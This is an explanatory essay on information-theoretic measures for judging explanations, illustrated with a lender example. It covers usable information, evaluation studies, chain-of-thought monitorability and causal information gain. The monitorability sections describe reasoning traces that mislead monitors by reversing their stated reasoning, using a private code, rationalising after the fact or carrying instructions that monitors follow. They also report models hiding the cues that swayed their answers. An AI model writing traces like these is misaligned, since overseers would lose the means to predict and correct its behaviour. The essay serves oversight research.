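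The lender's two codes show how this answers the puzzle. A clerk who can check only one code at a time gets 0 usable bits from the form, but the sentence "the codes match" gives him the full bit, even though it follows entirely from the form. By the data processing inequality, no calculation on X can increase the ordinary mutual information between X and Y. A calculation can increase usable information, however, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the calculation creates no new information and only makes what was there easier to use. On this view, much of what an explanation does is carry out a calculation for the reader.

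The value of the sentence now depends on the clerk. A colleague who routinely compares the codes gains nothing from it, and neither does someone who can't read its language. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a neural network's internal activity, which may contain much information about some property in a form too complex for a simple reader to extract. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the structure that a reader with limited computing power can learn and what looks random to that reader. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. It started from short rules and no human games, so classical theory implies that it acquired almost no information. They caution that their measure does not show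 whether the learned structure is relevant to any particular task.

Usable information also has a pointwise version, which scores single cases and can be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative score means the reader would have predicted better by ignoring the input. It also warns against treating the average of pointwise scores over a subgroup as the subgroup's usable information, since the reader learned her rules from a different mix of cases. An overseer would make this mistake by computing scores on all applications and then averaging them over the flagged ones.

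In practice the reader is usually another language model. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) scores written explanations by how much usable information they add to a vacuous one, which is a sentence that only combines the question and the answer. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is the refrigerator, the vacuous explanation is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. One copy of the evaluating model predicts the answer from the vacuous sentence alone, and a second copy predicts it from the vacuous sentence and the explanation together. The score is the log-probability the second copy gives the answer minus the log-probability the first copy gives it. REV rated vacuous explanations low, while scores based on the evaluator's accuracy rated them highly. An explanation of a wrong answer can also get a positive score if it supports that answer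 with new information, which is useful to an overseer trying to understand an error.

But the vacuous sentence already contains the answer, which leaves little uncertainty for an explanation to remove. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed how badly this can go wrong on true-or-false questions that take several steps of common sense. For whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human-written explanation lists facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The paper compared such lists with sentences that just gave away the answer.

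| Explanation | Plain usable information | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated as a sentence | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

A plain score gives "The answer is True" more than five times the credit it gives the facts. A balanced true-or-false question has an entropy of 0.693 in natural-log units, and the bare answer provides almost all the information the score can reward. RORA first trains a small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, which identifies the words that reveal it. It then rewrites those words to fit each possible answer and trains the evaluator to ignore them. RORA's ranking of explanations from four language models matched that of human judges.

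RORA may penalise some good explanations. "Her income is in the high band" fully explains an approval at the first lender, but a small model could predict the decision from the words "high band" alone and would probably mark them as a leak. To a reader who knows the rule, the true reason reveals the decision as surely as stating the decision would, so the amount of information can't distinguish the two. The true reason differs because the lender's model used the income band to reach its decision, and the score can't reflect that.

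Length is another problem. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found a correlation of 0.895 between the usable information in explanations and their average length across seven datasets. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because five of the datasets have scores between −0.0013 and 0.0044, so the correlation must depend heavily on the other two. One of those two has an average score of −0.222. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, the average cannot be negative, because a reader can always ignore the explanation, so the trained evaluator presumably did not learn the best rule available to it.

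Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested language models more broadly as stand-ins for human readers. The stand-in, or simulator, is given explanations of a text classifier's behavior, then predicts the classifier's output on new texts and is scored on accuracy. They chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators given only the task and the class names scored above 0.7, evidently because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations added little. One method described the class "dentist" by words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", and another by "Dentistry" and "teeth", but both scored 0.712 on a set of similar professions.

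Hiding the class names behind labels such as Class_1 removed this shortcut but created another. An explanation that only named the class behind each label then scored higher than every real method, though it contained no information about how the classifier worked. Three of the four simulators showed small gains from explanations. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse, but it also agreed less with the classifier overall, so its weaker ability may be part of the reason. A loan officer knows far less than these models about some subjects but far more about the applicants in her town, so a score computed with a language model as the reader could be too high or too low for her.

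## Predicting what the model will do

Statistical relevance works better for forecasting than for the overseer's other two tasks. The lender's branch manager can predict nine in ten decisions from postcodes, even though the model never reads them. Her predictions depend on the link between postcode and income in the town.

Suppose the lender opens a branch in a second town, where each postcode has equal numbers of applicants from the two income bands. The model hasn't changed, but the rule "more expensive postcode, approved" is now right only 50% of the time, and the information postcode gives about the decision falls from 0.53 bits to zero. The rule on income still gets every decision right. The manager may not notice the problem at first. If half of the new applicants live in the more expensive postcodes, she will expect half of all applications to succeed, based on her old approval rates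 of 90% and 10%, and half of them do. She will find the failure only if she checks each forecast against the actual decision.

In a third town, high earners rent flats in a cheap city centre. Only 30% of high-band applicants live in the more expensive postcodes, compared with 70% of low-band applicants. Postcode is informative again, at 0.12 bits, because anyone who knows the local pattern can predict 70% of decisions. The manager who applies her old rule is right only 30% of the time, which is worse than chance. Mutual information doesn't reveal that the link has reversed, because it measures only how strong the link is.

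### What a reasoning trace can reveal

Nobody can reduce a large language model to a rule as short as "it goes by income band". But many such models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read this text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, for signs of what the model will do. Often a second model, called the monitor, reads it instead. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) worked out how much accuracy a monitor can gain from the trace.

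Write X for the prompt, Z for the trace, O for the output and Y for the attribute that the overseer wants to predict, such as whether a letter refuses a loan or whether a program cheats on its tests. Y depends on the output, and perhaps on the prompt, but the trace affects it only through the output. Anwar and colleagues compare two ideal monitors that know all the true probabilities. One reads only the prompt, while the other also reads the trace. If δ is the accuracy that the second monitor gains over the first, then

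0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X)),

where I(Y;Z|X) is the information that the trace carries about the attribute beyond what the prompt already provides. The formula takes this information in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One bit is 0.69 nats.

The proof starts from the fact that an ideal monitor always names the most likely value of Y. Reading a trace changes the probabilities of Y's values, but the highest probability cannot rise by more than the total size of these changes. Pinsker's inequality limits that total to √(2K), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Averaged over prompts and traces, K is the mutual information. Because the square root is a concave function, averaging K before taking the root cannot make the limit smaller.

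Suppose approval and refusal are equally likely given the prompt, and a trace lets the ideal monitor predict the decision 60% of the time instead of 50%. This trace carries 0.020 nats, and the bound allows a gain of 20 points, twice the actual gain. One can halve the bound in every case because probabilities sum to one. Any rise in one probability comes with an equal fall elsewhere, so no single value can account for more than half of the total change. Even when halved, the bound is useful only when the trace carries little information. A trace that reveals the decision completely carries 0.69 nats, for which the original bound allows a gain of 118 points. At 0.001 nats, the original bound allows only 4.5 points, so an overseer would know that the trace is nearly useless for her purpose.

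Greeno used Fano's inequality to set an upper limit on a forecaster's accuracy. The inequality also gives the minimum information needed to reach a given accuracy. For a yes-or-no attribute with one bit of uncertainty, Anwar and colleagues calculate that a monitor needs at least 0.119 bits to be right 70% of the time, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%.

Traces can carry information about the attribute without making predictions more accurate. Suppose that 10% of a model's letters break some rule. The rate is 5% among the four-fifths of letters with ordinary traces and 30% among the fifth with suspicious ones. The traces carry 0.044 nats of information about violations, enough for the bound to allow an accuracy gain of 30 points. The actual gain is zero, because "no violation" is the best guess for every letter, with or without its trace. An overseer might still find the traces useful.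 If she has time to check a fifth of the letters, checking those with suspicious traces finds 60% of the violations, compared with 20% for letters chosen at random.

More often, the trouble is that the information concerns something else. Since Y depends only on the output and the prompt, the total information between trace and output splits into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

The information shared by the trace and the output has two parts. The first is about the attribute of interest, and the second is about everything else in the output. If the total is zero, so is the first part, and an ideal monitor gains no accuracy from reading the trace. A positive total doesn't guarantee a gain, because all of the information may be in the second part.

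Suppose a language model now writes the lender's letters. Given the prompt, approval and refusal are equally likely, and the model is equally likely to use a long or a short template whichever way it decides. The complete letter therefore has 2 bits of uncertainty. The trace discusses only layout and always names the template that the model goes on to use, so it carries 0 bits about the decision and 1 bit about the template. A monitor that reads the trace can still predict the decision only half the time, but it can always predict which customers will receive the long template. An overseer might need to know this if, for example, only the long template explains how to appeal.

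Anwar and colleagues show that if a model needs its trace to do the task, the total must be above zero. This doesn't guarantee that the trace is revealing, because the total can also be above zero when the model writes a justification after settling on its answer, or when the trace copies out part of the answer.

Some attributes of an output are usually easier to predict from the trace than others, and plans are easier to predict than details. Anwar and colleagues also compare an ideal monitor that reads the trace with one that reads the output itself, and find that the output monitor's advantage is at most √(2 I(Y;O|X,Z)). This quantity is large only if the trace leaves undetermined some aspects of the output that affect the attribute. For example, a trace that describes a correct recursive algorithm determines what kind of program will follow, but it may not determine whether the program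 will run out of memory, since that can depend on a detail the model chooses only when it writes the code.

A trace can help a real monitor predict a model's output even when it carries no information beyond the prompt. An ideal monitor knows the model's true probabilities, so if the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, the monitor can predict that output without the trace. The trace then adds zero bits, and the theoretical gain is zero. But a real monitor cannot work out in advance what a large model will do, and reading the trace might raise its accuracy from 50% to 100%. The relevant measure here is usable information, which is what a reader with limited abilities can extract. Anwar and colleagues use it to explain why real monitors sometimes predict better from the trace than from the output, which ideal monitors never do.

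### How a real monitor goes wrong

A real monitor forms some expectation of the output from the trace, then judges whether that output would have the attribute. It can go wrong at either step. Let q be the probabilities that the monitor gives to outputs after reading the trace, and v the probabilities that it gives to the attribute for each output. Its accuracy falls short of the ideal monitor's by at most √(2ε), where

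ε ≤ information gap + elicitation error.

The information gap is the average divergence between q and the model's true output probabilities given the prompt and trace. The elicitation error is the average divergence between v and the true probabilities of the attribute given the output. If the lender's model writes "route B" in its traces whenever it is about to refuse, a monitor that can't interpret the phrase has an information gap. A monitor that predicts the exact letter but can't determine whether its wording would mislead a customer has an elicitation error.

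Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for now, because current models are not good at hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. In many of the failures reported by other researchers, a plausible rationalisation in the trace distracted the monitor, or the trace contained instructions that the monitor followed. When a model does write its trace in code, the best monitor may be another copy of the same model. The copy assigns the right probabilities to what follows each trace, so its information gap is zero, but it can still misjudge the attribute.

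A toy case shows how large the information gap can be. Suppose the lender's model approves half of all applications, and its decision is always the opposite of the one its trace argues for. The trace determines the decision, so it carries one full bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome, and an information score would rate it as highly as a completely honest trace. But a reader who takes the text at face value is wrong every time. If she gives 99% probability to the decision that the trace argues for, her information gap is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

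This is an extreme version of the third town, where the manager's old rule pointed the wrong way, and the remedy is the same. The overseer could discover the reversal by comparing a handful of past traces with the decisions that followed, and could then predict every decision correctly by taking each trace to mean the opposite. This works only while the reversal is consistent. If the model switched at random between traces that matched its decisions and traces that reversed them, the traces would give no reader any information about what it would decide.

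Checking the model's overall behaviour would not reveal a reversal. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could keep the same overall distribution of outputs while changing what each trace means, in effect developing a private code. The lender's model could go from honest traces to reversed ones and still approve half of all applications. To discourage such codes, the paper's training method penalises changes in the outputs that follow a given trace and rewards traces that carry more information about the output.

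Their results suggest that more information usually helps real monitors. They applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model, separately for each of three collections of harmful requests. Monitors then read part of a trace and predicted whether the response would be safe. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on safe and on unsafe responses, so guessing gives 50%. For a monitor based on GPT-4.1-nano, the training raised this score from 60.5% to 70.2% on the first collection, from 64.1% to 67.4% on the second and from 61.3% to 66.1% on the third. On the first collection, the training also reduced unsafe responses from 25.7% to 19.0%, so the monitors were judging a model that behaved differently as well as one that wrote more informative traces.

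Training can also make traces less revealing when nobody intends it. In the same work, Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reach correct answers with shorter traces, which take less compute to produce. Another model rated how complete and readable the traces were on a scale from 0 to 4. On a set of hard science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. Their method for making traces more informative then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Much as in the second town, a forecaster's rule learned from past traces, such as "no mention of a problem, so no problem", can fail once training changes what the model leaves out.

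### Testing explanations by prediction

Researchers can also directly measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions of the model's output on changed inputs. The model first answers a question and explains its answer. An observer sees the question, the answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts how the model will answer the changed version. The observer then sees the explanation too and predicts again. Finally, the researchers run the model on the changed question and compare its answer with both predictions.

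Some earlier tests measured only how accurate observers were with the explanation. That gives the explanation credit for predictions that the observer would have got right anyway, so the first phase matters. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also adjust for how much room the first phase leaves for improvement. If A₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, their normalised gain is

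(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Going from 70% to 80% accuracy is a gain of 10 points, or a third of the possible improvement. A score of 1 means every prediction was correct with the explanation, and a negative score means the explanation made predictions less accurate.

The overseer in the earlier example can't tell whether the first lender's model goes by income or by postcode. She has seen it approve a high-income applicant from a more expensive postcode, and must predict what it will do if the same applicant gives a cheaper address. Without an explanation she can only guess. If she is told that the model went by income, she correctly predicts another approval, whereas the postcode explanation leads her to wrongly predict a rejection. But if the testers had drawn the second case at random from the town's real applicants, she would have predicted 90% of cases correctly with the postcode explanation,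 and it would have looked nearly as good as the true one. The result of the test therefore depends heavily on how the testers choose the second case.

Mayne and colleagues drew their questions from real records in seven well-known datasets, covering matters such as heart disease, income and whether an employee will resign. Each changed case was another record that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids absurd combinations, such as a patient whose details contradict each other medically, but when income and postcode both change, it is impossible to tell from the pair which of them mattered. The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with 7,000 pairs of cases and five other language models as observers. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement.

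Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction when given the explanation. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model and between 6% and 9% for the leading commercial models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures when the death toll was the same either way. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

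The kind of explanation matters as well. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small open models answer questions about encyclopedia passages. The observer, GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Hong and Roth counted how often the prediction exactly matched the model's answer across 1,204 question pairs.

| What the observer received | Gain in exact matches, in points |
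|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The influential evidence, rewritten fluently by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The single word or phrase that most influenced the answer | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A feature-attribution method identified the influential sentences and words. Such a method scores parts of the input by changing them and seeing how the output changes. The observer learned far more from a whole sentence than from a single word, and rewriting the evidence in better prose removed most of the benefit.

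A trace can contain information about the passage as well as about the model, and both can contribute to the large gain from traces. In one trace, the model noted that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. From this the observer correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded, as any careful model would have. Hong and Roth tested how much of the gain was specific to the model by having the observer use one model's trace to predict another model's answers. Traces from Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3 by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of the gain came from help with the task and perhaps a quarter from information specific to Llama 3. A manager who only wants accurate forecasts can use both, but an overseer who wants to know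 how this model differs from others should count only the smaller part.

Traces had no such advantage in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a study of yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge. The study gave two observers, a weaker language model and a stronger one, explanations of answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Traces raised the weaker observer's accuracy by 30 points on average, and explanations written afterwards raised it by 32. The stronger observer gained 15 and 16 points, since an observer that can already predict an answer learns less from an explanation of it.

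These gains may overstate what the observers learned. On one set of changed questions, the weaker observer was right 40.5% of the time without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. Observers could decline to guess if they thought the first answer did not determine the second, and declining evidently counted against them. Part of the gain may therefore come from observers guessing more often when they had explanations.

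Hong and Roth also changed the questions in several ways. "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car, or "all birds" might become "some birds". Replacing a key term usually produced the largest gains for the weaker observer. For the stronger observer, changing words such as "all" and "some" was among the changes that most reliably produced gains. An explanation's measured usefulness therefore depended partly on the test questions and the observer. People given GPT-4's explanations in the same test also predicted its answers more accurately.

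### Unusual behaviour in open-ended prompts

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) reported a much less encouraging result. To study behaviour whose causes nobody had planted or knew in advance, they ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. An investigating model flagged surprising responses, then edited the prompt in several ways and reran the model under study to see which edits changed the behaviour.

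In one case, the model Gemma 3 described code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Its description gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names were the cause, since it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else.

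Each of these experiments yields a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points, and an observer judges whether the claim is true. True claims came from edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that changed it by at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator had thought each of those edits promising enough to try.

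Karvonen and colleagues asked observers to predict what a model would do, first from the conversation alone and then with the model's own explanation of what it had done. The five observers ranged from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations came from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Neither model's ordinary explanations improved the predictions. The researchers then trained the models on the findings of earlier investigations to make their explanations more specific. The new explanations were confident and detailed but often wrong. They improved the weaker observers' predictions but worsened those of the stronger observers, who had been predicting well enough without them.

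| | Cases | What the observer already had | Gain from explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Records with a few listed features | Original case and answer | 3.8 to 10.8 points |
| Hong and Roth, passages | Two questions on one passage | Passage, question and answer | 18.4 to 24.0 points for traces, 2.8 to 4.5 for later explanations |
| Hong and Roth, yes-or-no questions | Original and altered question | Question and answer | About 30 points for a weaker observer, 15 for a stronger one |
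| Karvonen and colleagues | Surprising behaviour in open-ended prompts | Whole conversation | None |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ, and the details of the two studies support this. A patient record has perhaps ten features, so an explanation that mentions three or four of them, and which way each one counts, has a good chance of covering a change to one or two. A long conversation can change in far more ways, so a true explanation may have no bearing on whether, for example, renaming a parameter matters.

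The selection of cases matters at least as much. Karvonen and colleagues kept only behaviour that had surprised a capable model, so the obvious explanation was probably wrong or missing in these cases. Models tend to give the obvious explanation. In a related test, the researchers planted a cue in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion about the right answer, and looked at cases where the cue had changed the model's answer. When asked to explain its answer, Qwen3-8B mentioned the cue in 9% of these cases on multiple-choice questions, and in 1% when the cue was the user's own view of a moral dispute. For the larger model, the figures were 38% and 0%. Decisions about loans or heart disease mostly rest on features anyone would expect, so the obvious explanation is often correct there.

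The baselines may matter more than the choice of models in explaining why the two studies' results differ. The observers in the August study had the whole conversation and were often stronger than the model whose behaviour they were predicting, so there was less for an explanation to add. The choice of models is unlikely to be the main reason, because both studies included models from the Qwen 3 family, and Mayne and colleagues found gains for every Qwen model they tested, with larger gains for the larger ones.

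The main experiment in the August study had a similar result. It tested tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. Observers were scored on the chance that they would rate a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 when it read only the conversation, and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each of three tools. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, falling from 0.793 to 0.654 with one of them.

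In theory, seeing a model's internal activity as well as its text never makes an ideal monitor's predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues investigated why real observers gained nothing from it, focusing on a tool that describes internal activity in sentences. Among the 479 claims where an edit really did change the behaviour, the tool's output stated the connection between the two for only 3. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so they were statistically relevant on their own. But adding them to the predictions that an observer had made from the conversation improved its score by only 0.001, because the conversation already contained nearly all the information in them.

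The two studies also reach different conclusions about whether a model has information about itself that outsiders lack. Mayne and colleagues compared each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped observers more, even when the other model was stronger, which suggests some self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same evidence about one of them, then had both predict how various edits would affect that model. The model predicting itself did no better than the outsider. The tests differ, and a model's explanations could contain useful information even if the model can't predict how edits would affect it. Until this is settled, an overseer who wants a forecast has reason to ask a strong outside model as well as the model itself.

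An overseer can often do better by running the changed prompt than by predicting its result. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can query the model can do this. Each of their investigations included several edits and many repeated responses, and cost roughly one to two dollars in fees for the investigating model. Explanations are most valuable for questions that no simple edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Nobody can check the forecasts for those questions either, so the results on checkable cases are the best available guide to how far to trust an explanation.

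In another of their examples, a user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to pick two and write a short story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and the reason given in its reasoning trace was that the show had been a big hit. The trace was an excellent guide to what the model would do with the same list. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, even though the show was just as famous.

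## Separating causes of a decision from correlates

The simplest way to find out whether a decision depended on an input is to change only that input and run the model again, as the investigator did by moving *Phineas and Ferb* to the end of the list. But changing inputs one at a time can miss causes when either would be enough on its own. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor. If an applicant has both, removing either one doesn't change the approval, so an overseer who tested only single changes would conclude that neither mattered. To see their effect, she has to remove both together. With twenty yes-or-no inputs there are more than a million combinations, so she needs a way to choose which ones to try and a way to summarise the results.

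### The model's output and the outcome in the world

The overseer must also decide whether she wants to explain the model's output or the outcome it predicts. Suppose the lender replaces its model with one that predicts who will repay. In the training data, people who pay their bills by direct debit default less often, mostly because they have steady incomes, so the new model gives them better scores. An applicant who switches to direct debit raises her predicted chance of repaying and may now get the loan, but she is no more likely to repay, because her income is no steadier. If she had instead found a steadier job after sending in the form, that might have changed whether she repaid, but the model's output would have stayed the same.

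People can easily mistake an explanation of a model's output for an explanation of the real-world outcome. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) gives the example of LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around one case to find which features would change the decision. Changing those features would not necessarily change the real outcome, because the model learned from observed data, in which a feature and the outcome may merely share a cause.

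*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates the two questions by giving each feature two variables, its true value for the person and the value that goes into the algorithm. Normally these are equal. An experiment on the model changes only the value that goes in, so the experimenter needs to know just one causal fact, that the inputs cause the output. How income, bill-paying and repayment affect each other in people's lives doesn't matter for the experiment. An overseer asking about repayment does need to know how they affect each other, and she cannot learn it from access to the model.

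### Causal information gain

Simoes and colleagues give interventional information a precise definition, which they call causal information gain. Let Y be the outcome and X the variable to set. One first takes the entropy of Y before anyone intervenes. Next, one chooses an intervention protocol X′, which states how often to set X to each of its values, independently of everything else. For each value x, one works out the entropy of Y that remains after someone sets X to x, written H(Y | do(X = x)). Averaging these entropies over the protocol gives the causal entropy, and subtracting that average from the original entropy gives the gain:

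I_c(Y | do(X ~ X′)) = H(Y) − Σ P(X′ = x) H(Y | do(X = x)).

Their example is an ice-cream shop whose daily sales are low, medium or high, scored 0, 1 and 2. Warm weather adds one point and advertising adds another. Half of all days are warm, and the shop advertises on a quarter of days. Sales are therefore 0 on 3/8 of days, 1 on 1/2 and 2 on 1/8, with an entropy of 1.41 bits. The number of people wearing shorts follows the weather on all but about one day in 64.

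Counting the people in shorts nearly reveals the weather and leaves about 0.85 bits of uncertainty about sales. Knowing only whether the shop advertised leaves 1 bit, all of it from the weather. Shorts therefore have more mutual information with sales, but advertising is the better thing to change. If the owner pays passers-by to wear shorts, the weather and the advertising stay as they were, and the uncertainty about sales stays at 1.41 bits. If she sets the advertising, only the weather remains uncertain, and the uncertainty about sales falls to 1 bit.

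| | Information from observing it | Information gained by setting it |
|---|---|---|
| People wearing shorts | 0.56 bits | 0 bits |
| Advertising | 0.41 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Postcode (first lender) | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Income band (first lender) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Likewise, half of the applications to the lender still succeed whichever postcode the overseer sets, so the entropy of the decision stays at 1 bit. Setting the income band reduces it to zero.

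Both columns use the same entropy formula but put different probabilities into it. Mutual information, which gives postcode 0.53 bits, uses P(Y | X = x), the frequencies among cases where X happened to be x. Causal information gain uses P(Y | do(X = x)), the probabilities when an intervention sets X to x. If postcode affected income, moving people at random would yield 0.53 bits of causal information gain, but changing the postcode on their forms would still yield none.

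Using interventions also changes how the score treats rare conditions. The second lender's flag carried only 0.0017 bits because it appeared on one file in a thousand. If an overseer sets the flag on half of all files, and the flag itself forces the denial, the gain is 0.44 bits. This partly answers Woodward's objection that explanatory power should not depend on how common a condition is, but the score now depends on how often the overseer sets the flag. If she set it on only one file in a thousand, the gain would again be 0.0017 bits.

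The score can be misleading even about causes. A follow-up, *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024), shows that the gain can be negative. For example, if a model approves every ordinary file and half of the 1% marked "refer", its decisions have an entropy of 0.045 bits. Marking every file would raise the entropy to 1 bit, so the gain is about −0.95. It is negative because the mark affects decisions by making them harder to predict.

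The gain can also be zero for a real cause. Suppose 90% of applicants are residents, clerks enter the residence code correctly nine times in ten, and the model approves an application only if the code matches official records. The approval rate is 90%. Setting every code to "resident" leaves it at 90%, while setting every code to "non-resident" cuts it to 10%. Both rates have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is zero under every protocol, even though setting every code to "non-resident" would reverse most decisions. A nonzero gain therefore shows that X affects Y, but a gain of zero does not rule out an effect, so the overseer should also look at the approval rates.

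Causal information gain, unlike mutual information, does not obey the data processing inequality. When X affects Z only through Y, setting X can remove more uncertainty about Z than about Y. Suppose a model approves applicants in the middle and high income bands and rejects those in the low band. Half of all applicants have jobs and are equally likely to be in the middle or high band, while the rest are in the low band. If everyone had a job, the uncertainty about income would fall by half a bit, from 1.5 bits to 1, but the uncertainty about the decision would fall by a full bit, from 1 to zero.

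### Causal specificity

Philosophers of biology had already proposed a related measure. Woodward had argued that causes differ in how specific they are to their effects. A radio's tuning dial is more specific than its power switch, because each position of the dial brings in a different station. In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) measured specificity by the mutual information between interventions on a cause and the resulting effect. They applied this measure to DNA and other factors in a simple model of how cells produce messenger RNA. They showed that a cause's specificity is well defined only given a probability for each of the cause's values. According to Simoes and colleagues, Griffiths and colleagues treated all interventions as equally likely.

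Mutual information of this kind compares the entropy after each intervention with the entropy of all the interventions' pooled results. With that baseline, the score cannot be negative, and it reflects the residence code's effect on approval. If the overseer sets the code each way in half of the cases, the pooled approval rate is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing which code she set reduces the entropy to 0.47 bits, so the code scores 0.53.

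A cause is as specific as possible when each setting fully determines the effect and no two settings have the same effect. Mutual information captures the first condition better than the second. Suppose a lender records income in eight bands and approves the top four. If the band is set at random, it provides 1 bit of information about the decision, the same as for a lender that has only two bands and approves the top one, even though most moves from one of the eight bands to the next don't change the decision. *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (2019) adds a measure called variation of causal information to capture the second condition. In its standard form, variation of information is the uncertainty about the effect given the cause plus the uncertainty about the cause given the effect, which is zero for the two-band lender and 2 bits for the eight-band lender.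 Those 2 bits distinguish between applicants in ways that don't affect the decision, so an explanation can leave them out.

### Grouping cases by their effects

Salmon's homogeneous partition was meant to leave out idle distinctions too, but it groups cases by what one can infer from them. Shalizi notes that Salmon never distinguishes P(Y | X = x) from P(Y | do(X = x)) in his formulas, although he knew the difference and relied on possible experiments when he discussed screening off. Grouping cases by P(Y | do(X = x)) gives a causal partition. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) shows how the two partitions are related.

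In their main example, a behaviour, such as the firing of a nerve cell, depends partly on an image. Two hidden coin flips determine what the image contains. Heads on the first adds a vertical bar, and heads on the second adds a horizontal bar. The horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely. Heads on the first coin also makes it more likely, but directly rather than through the vertical bar. An experimenter who draws a vertical bar on the image doesn't change the coin, so this doesn't affect the behaviour.

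Write i for an image and h for the state of the hidden causes. The two probabilities of the behaviour T are

P(T | i) = Σ P(T | i, h) P(h | i) for an image that occurs naturally, and

P(T | man(i)) = Σ P(T | i, h) P(h) for one that the experimenter puts in place.

The only difference is in the weights. A natural image is evidence about the hidden causes, whereas an image that the experimenter chose is not. With invented figures, the four kinds of image might compare like this:

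| Image | Probability of the behaviour, natural image | Probability of the behaviour, image set by experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 10% | 30% |
| Vertical bar only | 50% | 30% |
| Horizontal bar only | 40% | 60% |
| Both bars | 80% | 60% |

The causal partition has two groups, each formed by merging two of the statistical partition's four. Chalupka and colleagues' Causal Coarsening Theorem generalises this. For almost all systems of this type that produce a given statistical partition, the causal partition either matches it or can be formed by merging its groups. The statistical partition therefore almost always contains every causal distinction, usually along with others that make no causal difference.

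"Almost all" allows exceptions that require an exact coincidence. If the first coin and the horizontal bar each raised the probability by 40 percentage points, natural images with only a vertical bar and those with only a horizontal bar would both have a probability of 50%. They would fall into one statistical group even though their effects differ (30% and 70%). The slightest change in either increase alone would separate them. The proof shows that any such match must satisfy a polynomial equation in the system's probabilities, and that the solutions have zero volume in the space of all possible probabilities.

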